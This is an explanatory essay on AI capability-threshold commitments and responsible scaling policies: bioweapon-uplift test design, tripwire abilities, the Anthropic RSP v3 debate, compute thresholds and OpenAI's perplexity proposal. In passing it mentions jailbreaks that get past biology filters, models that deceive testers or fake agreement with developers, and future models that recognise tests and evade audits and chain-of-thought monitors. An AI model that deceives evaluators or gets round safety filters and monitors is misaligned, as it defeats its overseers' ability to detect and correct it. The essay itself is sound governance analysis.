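# Capability-threshold commitments for AI, and tests of whether AI speeds up AI research

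## What a capability-threshold commitment is

A capability-threshold commitment is a rule, set in advance, that if an AI system has a particular dangerous ability, then certain safeguards or limits must be in place. Many writers therefore call it an if-then commitment. Until those measures are in place, the developer delays release, stops training, or restricts access to the model. A company can adopt such a rule for its own models, a legislature can impose one, and rival companies or states can agree on one.

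Capability-threshold commitments suit AI because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have built it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster. Under such a commitment, the developer decides how to respond to an ability before anyone knows when, or whether, it will appear. Defenders of these commitments argue that people who disagree about the timing can still agree on the response.

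A capability-threshold commitment needs four parts: an ability that triggers it, a test that detects the ability, a required response, and a body that decides whether the commitment has been triggered and whether the response is good enough. Without a test, a company can't know when its commitment applies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses five headings: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The lists differ mainly because METR separates the protections a developer must have from the pause it must make without them, while the four-part list counts both as the response.

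### Models, training and deployment

These rules apply to frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines them as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) defines them by danger, as highly capable AI that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A model that led the field two years ago may no longer count under the Seoul definition, but it could still count under the Oxford one if it could help someone do great harm.

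Companies build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. This produces the weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with a copy and enough hardware can use to run the model. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to teach the model skills such as programming and to train it to refuse certain requests. A dangerous ability can therefore appear partway through pretraining or months after it, so a developer who tests only once, just before release, may test too late.

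A developer can also turn a model into an AI agent by giving it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and letting it work through a long task with little supervision. The same weights can do more as an agent than as a chatbot, so testers have to decide which one to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models. "Evaluation" is a broader term that also covers experiments with human participants.

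Public deployment makes a model available to customers. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, which often starts earlier. The first company policies differed on whether their deployment rules covered internal use. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, required safeguards for both internal and external use. OpenAI, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), defined deployment as release for external impact, so its ban on deploying a model rated "high" still let the company keep developing that model under tighter security. Whether a policy covers internal use matters most when the danger is that a model speeds up AI research, because that research happens inside the company.

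### One example: the novice and the biological weapon

Someone with the right training could make certain biological weapons on a modest budget, but few people have that training, and very few of those who do want to make them. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that protection. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, explained this case step by step in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute.

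His trigger is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He explains in footnotes that the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent. He did not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

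A company that writes a trigger like this has to define the novice and choose a baseline for measuring how much the model helps. OpenAI's 2023 threshold covered anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks. It expressly excluded other companies' models from the baseline, which keeps developers from excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's is just as dangerous.

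In the ideal test for this ability, which nobody should run, testers would recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give them all basic equipment and a search engine, give half of them the model as well, tell them to make the weapon, and count the successes in each group. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes more practical alternatives. Testers can set tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel, to learn where in the process advice helps most. Or they can simply ask the model questions about biology and compare its answers with people's, which was the most common method when Karnofsky wrote in 2024. OpenAI sketched an intermediate test, in which undergraduates with some biology coursework write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, using either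 a search engine alone or a search engine and the model.

A model that fails a question-and-answer test very probably cannot coach a beginner through months of laboratory work, because answering questions is easier. Doing well on the test doesn't show that a model can do the coaching. Even failure is weak evidence unless the testers worked hard at elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model trained to refuse will fail a biology test it could have passed, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away.

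Since nobody can place the dangerous level exactly, a careful developer sets its tests to trigger before a model reaches it. In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better methods. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model reaches the trigger point just after a test, its effective compute can grow at most fourfold past that point before the next test, which leaves a margin of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5 times. This margin holds only if ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and the company has guessed the dangerous level correctly, and in 2023 it had little evidence for either.

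Once the trigger is met, the Carnegie Endowment version sets two conditions. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and may store the model only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither condition is enough alone. Refusals and monitoring may stop customers, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer who finds a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets round the model's restrictions. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. Taken literally, the storage condition also forbids publishing the weights for anyone to download. Karnofsky left open whether the risk justifies giving up the benefits of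 open models.

A test may come too late, after the model has already passed the threshold. In that case, Anthropic planned to lock down access to the weights immediately, then convene a group including the chief executive and the head of information security to decide whether to delete them.

Someone also has to decide what a test result means. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a Preparedness team ran the evaluations, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and made a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. The company's leadership appointed the advisory group and could decide without it. Anthropic named a Responsible Scaling Officer to report to its board every quarter and required the board's approval for any change to the policy. Both companies kept the decision in-house, although OpenAI also promised audits by independent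 third parties. If biology results were ambiguous when a launch was weeks away and a rival's model was already on sale, the decision would depend heavily on who interpreted the results and what they stood to lose by treating them as a warning.

Supporters of capability-threshold commitments disagree about who should write and enforce them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, distinguished three camps. The first would leave the commitments to companies. The second would have governments require companies to write commitments and keep them, without dictating the content. The third would have governments write the commitments themselves. Transformer favored the second approach, arguing that companies under competitive pressure will ignore commitments that nobody enforces, and that too little is known about dangerous capabilities to set specific thresholds in law.

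### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

The trigger in the biology example is a capability threshold, a level of a specified ability. AI policy also uses compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A regulator might apply a rule to every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, but this only roughly predicts what the model will be able to do.

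A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Risk is closest to what the public cares about, but it is very hard to estimate because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how good the defences are, as well as on the model.

Policies mix the three. Anthropic used the amount of computation to decide when to test its models' capabilities. The text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments lets a company define its thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people use the model.

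### Where the idea came from

The first policies of this kind date from 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities, had been developing "responsible scaling policies". "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable through more computation or better methods. Anthropic put the first such policy into effect on 19 September 2023 and credited both. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous pathogens. Anthropic defined the level its models had reached and the next one up, and promised to define each higher level before training models at the level just below it.

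ARC Evals published its own general account a week later, on 26 September. Some readers worried that it would be read as an argument that company policies could replace law. ARC Evals staff edited it in October to rule out that reading, and wrote that they expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In December, ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit called METR.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its beta framework, which graded models from "low" to "critical" in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's equivalent on 17 May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds "critical capability levels" and set them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. All three companies have since revised their policies.

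On 21 May 2024, four days after the Google DeepMind announcement, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies, listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds.

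The pledge was voluntary. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change its approach if it explained the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the pledge in the same UK government release and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

Publication is the easiest part of the pledge for an outsider to check, and the record is mixed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twenty signatories and twelve published policies as of December 2025, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has listed Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had published no policy.

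Checking whether a company has done what it wrote down is much harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, reports commitments so vague that readers struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it kept its word. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

METR acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also said that for some abilities, including automating AI research, adequate protection might require major scientific advances, and a developer might have to promise to pause indefinitely. A self-imposed commitment this demanding works only if someone can measure the ability well enough, the warning comes early enough for the response to matter, and the developer keeps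 its promise even when doing so is expensive.

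## Why settle the response before the ability appears

People often can't agree on AI safety rules because they disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive. Someone who expects a model to be able to coach a bioterrorist within three years wants safeguards now, while someone who expects that in thirty years, or never, sees only their cost. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested that these two people could agree on what a developer must do if the ability arrives. The first can expect the rule to require safeguards soon, and the second to pay for little beyond some testing.

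Agreeing early also gives companies time to build safeguards that can't be put in place quickly. A company can't hire a security team and harden its systems in the week a test comes back positive. If it expects the ability by a certain year, it can work backwards to decide what to staff now. Karnofsky cited Anthropic, which had reported that several of its teams had to speed up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next level of safeguards in time. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies have a commercial reason to get good at protecting their models because only well-protected ones may be sold.

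A company without a rule decides what to do about a dangerous model after it has built the model and spent the money, when a rival is about to launch. A rule adopted two years earlier at least makes it embarrassing to ignore the danger. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a well-chosen commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but a badly chosen one can make it harder to do the right thing.

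### Two parties and one rule

An example with invented numbers shows how far the agreement extends. Suppose an ability would do 100 units of harm if it arrived without safeguards. Safeguards would prevent all of that harm and cost 20 units, which the developer pays only if a test finds the ability. Testing costs 1 unit whether or not it finds the ability. The alternative is a three-year pause starting today, which also prevents all the harm but forgoes 40 units of benefits. (This assumption favours the pause, since the danger could return when it ends.) A worried party puts the chance of the ability arriving within three years at 80 percent, and a sceptic puts it at 5 percent.

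The expected value of the rule, compared with doing nothing, is *p*(*H* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*fC* − *K*, where *p* is the chance that the ability arrives, *H* is the harm the response would prevent, *C* is the cost of the response, *f* is the chance of a false alarm if the ability is absent, and *K* is the fixed cost of having the rule.

| Option | Worried party (80%) | Sceptic (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule, no false alarms | 0.8 × 80 − 1 = 63 | 0.05 × 80 − 1 = 3 |
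| Immediate pause | 0.8 × 100 − 40 = 40 | 0.05 × 100 − 40 = −35 |
| Rule with a 20% false-alarm rate | 62.2 | −0.8 |
| Rule with 10 units of upfront cost | 54 | −6 |

The worried party prefers the rule to the pause, and the pause to doing nothing. The sceptic rejects the pause but accepts the rule. Both believe that if the ability arrives, it is worth accepting a loss of 20 to prevent a loss of 100. They disagree only about how likely the ability is to arrive.

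The sceptic drops out of the agreement once the false-alarm rate passes about 16 percent, because she thinks the ability will almost certainly be absent and so expects nearly every alarm to be false. The rate hardly matters to the worried party. Test designers therefore face a trade-off, because setting a test to trigger well before the dangerous level reassures the worried party but makes the sceptic more likely to have to respond to a danger that never comes.

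Upfront cost causes the same problem. The sceptic will accept at most 4 units in advance, while the worried party would accept up to 64. Two of the advantages claimed for these rules therefore conflict, because a rule that gets slow safeguards started early also imposes costs before the ability appears. The sceptic's upfront cost stays small only if preparation is inexpensive or the developer would have wanted the same safeguards anyway. It helps that, as Karnofsky noted, many different dangers call for similar measures, above all strong security for model weights.

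The parties also have to agree on how dangerous the ability would be. A sceptic who puts the harm at 10 units will refuse to spend 20 on preventing it, no matter when the ability appears. Karnofsky conceded that testers can probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, so the rule is unlikely to satisfy people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

### What happened when a company tried it

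Karnofsky has worked on one such rule himself, and he is not impartial. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he had disclosed that he is married to the company's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He published his account in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped what many readers had taken to be a promise to pause on its own if necessary.

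Karnofsky credits the earlier policy with a partial success. It had required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built filters for this largely because of the policy, but engineers also had to fit them into the company's products, other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt, and the firms that resell the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks these groups would not have coordinated this work without a public goal that the whole company recognised, though he is unsure it deserved so much effort.

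Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, doubted that the filters hinder a serious attacker much. He guessed that jailbreaking any model would take roughly ten hours of work. But the example he cited involved a chemical weapon, and Anthropic had excluded chemical weapons from the filters' scope at the time. One of the people behind that example replied that a later bypass for biology took about 40 hours and had since been fixed. The filters are a modest obstacle, but probably a larger one than Anthropic would have built without the rule.

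The next level of safeguards motivated nobody in the same way. People generally understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without halting or nearly halting development. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope the requirement never took effect. He concluded that a commitment motivates work when its target is ambitious but achievable.

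Karnofsky's account is less favourable to the idea that an early rule protects a decision from commercial pressure. If Anthropic had declared that its models had crossed a higher threshold, it could have been obliged to pause alone, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that they fell short. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the same incentive. Because the rule had already settled the response to a positive result, the pressure shifted to deciding whether the result was positive.

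### Is the rule wrong in principle?

A conditional rule needs a threshold, and there may be no good place to set one. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the "grey zone". He once imagined a threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid doing serious harm but late enough to persuade governments to act, and he now thinks that was a mistake. A company that pauses in the grey zone may appear to be raising a false alarm.

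Some harms have no useful threshold. Karnofsky's primer says that these commitments suit dangers that arrive as a few distinct catastrophes, and that it may be better to notice and react to harms that build up through many small incidents. People also can't write a commitment for a danger nobody has thought of.

Another argument is based on the rules people would have written in the past. Suppose someone in 2020 had listed behaviors that should lead to a pause in AI development, such as a model seeming to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' aims. Supporters of "retroactive if-then commitments" say that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, and that development continued anyway. They want companies to act as if they had signed one, and to pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. They think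 companies should pause even if a system only looks potentially dangerous.

This argument has some merit. People get used to each new ability, and if nobody wrote a line down, nobody has to explain why it moved. But the list was written after the events, so it doesn't show which lines people would have chosen in 2020, or whether crossing them would have been dangerous. A model that deceives a tester in an experiment may still be too weak to do much harm. If anything, the argument is a reason to write lines down early and record why they were chosen, so that when a model crosses one, people can check whether those reasons still hold.

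Karnofsky proposed revising badly placed thresholds. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* he compared the first company policies to a software company's "minimum viable product", a rough version released early and improved with use. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of ways a reactor core might fail, and drug regulators can ask for trials, but nobody can yet run an equivalent study on an AI model that does not exist. He thought mature methods could take decades, and he considered it unrealistic to halt AI for that long and unappealing to let it proceed without rules. He therefore asked critics to worry less about a policy's lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

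Laws are harder to treat this way, because every amendment means another political fight. He suggested that legislatures could require companies to publish their practices and submit to outside audits, while leaving the details to the companies. Legislatures could also set up expert institutes with limited powers or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms.

### Will anyone keep it?

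A commitment is weak if the company that made it can rewrite it, and the 2026 argument over this point became bitter. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic accepted that everyone had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but said they had not expected it to remove the if-then structure, which people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

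The original design allowed exceptions to a pause. METR's 2023 post suggested that a company might continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it said openly that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's primer included a similar exception. Someone who read the policies closely had less reason to expect a company to pause alone than someone who relied on what employees said about the policies.

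Some people expected this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping advanced AI development, said after the revision that he had been right to call the policy empty. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had said so in advance. A comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written before the revision, is better evidence of foresight. The commenter wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably would not pause until it had sufficient safeguards. By 2026 Karnofsky largely agreed. He did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he thought some competitors would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

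People often confuse this objection with the previous one, but the two call for different remedies. If companies won't keep a sound rule, governments can write it into law so that companies can't change it and their rivals must follow it too. If nobody can tell where the threshold should be, enforcement doesn't help, and a law could lock in the mistake. Anthropic's experience supports both objections, though the evidence that a company won't restrain itself alone is stronger than the evidence that no workable threshold exists.

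### Did it crowd out something better?

Habryka's larger complaint is about wasted effort. Around 2023, he wrote, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow it down directly and asking for conditional promises. He guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into building the tests and writing the policies for the second plan. He described the result as "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He would rather have spent the effort on explaining the danger to policymakers and on measures that take effect at once, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres.

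Others in the LessWrong discussion disputed the 60 percent, but nobody produced a proper count. A METR leader replied that only two or three of its employees had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. In response, another participant listed more than a dozen who had been around the field for years. Tests also have uses that don't depend on any commitment, such as showing governments what current models can do.

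*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 essay, predicted that company policies would make effective regulation easier, partly by showing lawmakers what companies already do. In a 2024 primer, Karnofsky imagined that regulators might start building on tested commitments in about two years. In February 2026, he said that requiring companies to have such a policy was a substantial part of the most promising regulation, citing California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but that lawmakers had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the original policy, wrote that the plan had always depended on turning into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

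The criticism is right that the effort produced little conditional law, but that doesn't show that a campaign for a slowdown would have done better. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that the world would pause if everyone shared his views, but he backed conditional rules because he expected more people to support them. In 2026 he saw a lack of political will for slowing AI in any form, and he thought direct calls for a pause had fared even worse.

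Under the invented numbers, a rule that developers keep with probability *q* is worth 64*q* − 1 to the worried party. A campaign for a pause that succeeds with probability *r*, and leaves the party no worse off if it fails, is worth 40*r*. If the pause were certain, the worried party should choose the rule only if *q* is above about 64 percent. If the campaign has a 10 percent chance of success, a *q* of 8 percent is enough to favor the rule. The dispute is over these two probabilities. Habryka thinks *q* is close to zero for a rule that companies write for themselves, and Karnofsky thought in early 2026 that *r* was close to zero.

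## How a threshold is chosen and made measurable

To keep a commitment, a developer has to know when it applies. The first company policies set thresholds without explaining how the companies had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply that reasoning. He called a capability that triggers a commitment a "tripwire", and proposed six tripwires and a set of conditions that any other candidate should meet.

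### From a feared harm to a line on a scale

Choosing a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of who would do what with an AI system and how that would hurt people. One of Karnofsky's cases is political persuasion. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited customers from using their models for it. If models became very good at persuasion, the main beneficiaries might be people willing to break those rules or steal the model weights, and they could tilt elections in many democracies.

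The next step is to identify the ability that the harm requires. Campaigns already persuade voters with advertisements and canvassers, so the new danger would be persuasion at a far lower price. Karnofsky therefore defined the tripwire as the ability to dramatically increase the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured as effect per dollar.

That definition leads to an observable indicator. Researchers have studied how well television advertising and canvassing change votes, and their results can be used to estimate the cost per changed vote. A persuasion expert could design the best AI-based campaign she can, try it on randomly assigned volunteers, and compare its cost per changed vote with those estimates.

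The last step is to set the level, which depends on more than the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary campaigning costs $200 per changed vote and that changing 50,000 votes would change an election's result. Changing the result then costs $10 million. If a model lowered the cost to $20 a vote, the total would be $1 million, and at $2 a vote it would be $100,000, which a small group could raise. Whoever chooses among these levels has to judge how many groups could raise each sum and would want to spend it this way, which no experiment on the model can settle.

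The second step is easy to get wrong, because an ability can help an attacker even if lacking it wasn't what held him back. Karnofsky's example is the discovery of software vulnerabilities. An attacker needs much more than a vulnerability and the code to exploit it, and software makers can use the same AI model to find and repair their own flaws. The danger becomes serious if people find valuable flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A sensible threshold would therefore compare the rate of discovery with the rate of repair, rather than just count discoveries.

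Karnofsky set five conditions for a tripwire. The ability must lead to a plausible threat. The safeguards against that threat must be hard to build, since a developer can wait to add easy ones until the danger appears. The damage without safeguards must be very high, which he took to mean a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The ability must be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test. Finally, it must be possible for the ability to arrive fairly soon.

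The damage condition excludes many abilities because it accounts for how people would respond to the first incidents. For example, an AI model might be very useful for fraud, but banks would probably spend more on detecting fraud after the first cases, before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky also left out some abilities because another tripwire would give early warning of them.

To make the descriptions precise, he paired each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passes might still be unable to cause the harm outside the laboratory, but no practical test would remain that could show this, so he thought the developer should assume a strong possibility that the danger is real. The limit eval also helps people design cheaper tests, based on simpler tasks that a model would have to manage to pass the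 limit eval.

| Tripwire ability | Possible damage, according to Karnofsky | Hardest feasible test |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Trillions of dollars, judging by COVID-19 | Novices use the model to attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty |
| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Possibly more than a natural pandemic | People with some expertise use the model on safe tasks that normally need top experts |
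| Raising such a state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Hard to estimate | Cyber specialists use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers see whether they find flaws faster |
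| Dramatically cheaper professional persuasion | Hard to quantify | Experts try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Speculative, but possibly extreme | The model attempts real research tasks, and developers watch for faster progress |

The second test has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

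The case for some of these six tripwires is stronger than for others. The two weapons tripwires easily meet the damage condition if the comparison with COVID-19 holds. Karnofsky conceded that the case for the two cyber tripwires was probably weaker, and he gave no dollar figure for persuasion. He and his collaborators made rough damage estimates after talking to company staff, government AI safety institutes and subject experts, but he did not publish an in-depth analysis of any of the threats. He presented the list as a starting point for argument.

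### Ability, risk or computation

A developer could set a threshold for risk itself instead of for capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this approach more principled, but because risk is so hard to estimate, they recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

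Another invented example shows how a risk threshold can be turned into a capability threshold. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that someone uses a particular model to carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. If 20 people a year would seriously try, and each has a probability *s* of succeeding with the model's help, the yearly chance of an attack is about 20*s*. To meet the government's limit, *s* must be at most 1 in 20,000. If only two people a year would try, *s* can be as high as 1 in 2,000. Nobody knows whether the right figure is two or 20, so the right capability threshold is uncertain by a factor of ten.

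The exercise is still useful because it exposes assumptions left unstated in a capability threshold. Under the government's limit in this example, the 10 percent chance of success in Karnofsky's bioweapons trigger would be acceptable only if someone made a serious attempt no more than about once a century. Anyone who expects more frequent attempts should want a lower trigger or admit to accepting more risk.

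Whoever chooses 1 in 1,000 also chooses on behalf of people who may never use the model. Koessler and her co-authors therefore think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and they would let those thresholds decide more cases directly if risk estimates became more reliable.

Computation is much easier to measure than ability. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the total is about 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could check this total against chip purchases and electricity records. So regulators have used computation as a stand-in for ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold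 at 10^26.

The same amount of computation produces better models as methods improve, so a regulator who wants to catch a given ability has to keep lowering the compute threshold. If researchers halve the computation needed for that ability every year, after three years a training run of 10^25 FLOP yields what would once have taken 8 × 10^25. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus wrote, in a personal capacity, that efficiency gains make up a very large part of the way AI speeds up AI research. A compute threshold would miss these gains entirely.

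### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well they predict text. This measure reflects better methods as well as more computation, and it doesn't depend on choosing a particular dangerous ability.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, testers run the model on "held-out" text, meaning text that the developer kept out of its training, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

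cross-entropy loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = e^(cross-entropy loss)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these numbers add up to about −3.32. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a loss of 0.83, and e^0.83 gives a perplexity of about 2.3. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equal to that of a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

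Cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity. Pachocki reported his results as log-perplexity. The table adds the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token, calculated on the assumption that he used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
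| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Further new abilities, which he cannot name |

On this scale, the model behind the first ChatGPT scores only ten percentage points lower than one that solves research problems in mathematics. A common limit would therefore need precise measurements, since an error of 0.04 could hide the difference between 0.8 and 0.76.

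Pachocki bases his argument on the view that pretraining gives a model many latent abilities, which prompting, tools and later training bring out. Developers replace benchmarks that become too easy, but he expects progress in pretraining to remain informative. He also thinks AI could produce a sudden run of discoveries in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

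He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wants developers to have agreed, by the time anyone first uses a model in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, on how to test such models and challenge their safety cases. He expects these models to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests.

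### Can companies compare their scores?

Pachocki lists the difficulty of comparing companies as a weakness of his own proposal. Part of the problem is the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity (loss per token) is 0.8. If the second's divides it into 200, its log-perplexity is 1.0. The second model looks worse only because its tokens are longer.

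A fairly simple remedy for this part of the problem is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Both models in the example then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure for future comparisons. Taylor and McCoy had proposed another way to adjust for different tokenizers in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

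Microsoft has already made one direct comparison by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission. The two companies use the same tokenizer. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman said was in the same range as the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. He described Microsoft's access to the test set as a special case.

The choice of text is harder to fix. OpenAI's scores come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival model trained on less code of this kind could score badly and still be just as capable in biology. In *PALOMA*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from many kinds of text rather than assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to another. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general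 abilities of OpenAI's early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he reported the code scores because OpenAI relies on them most.

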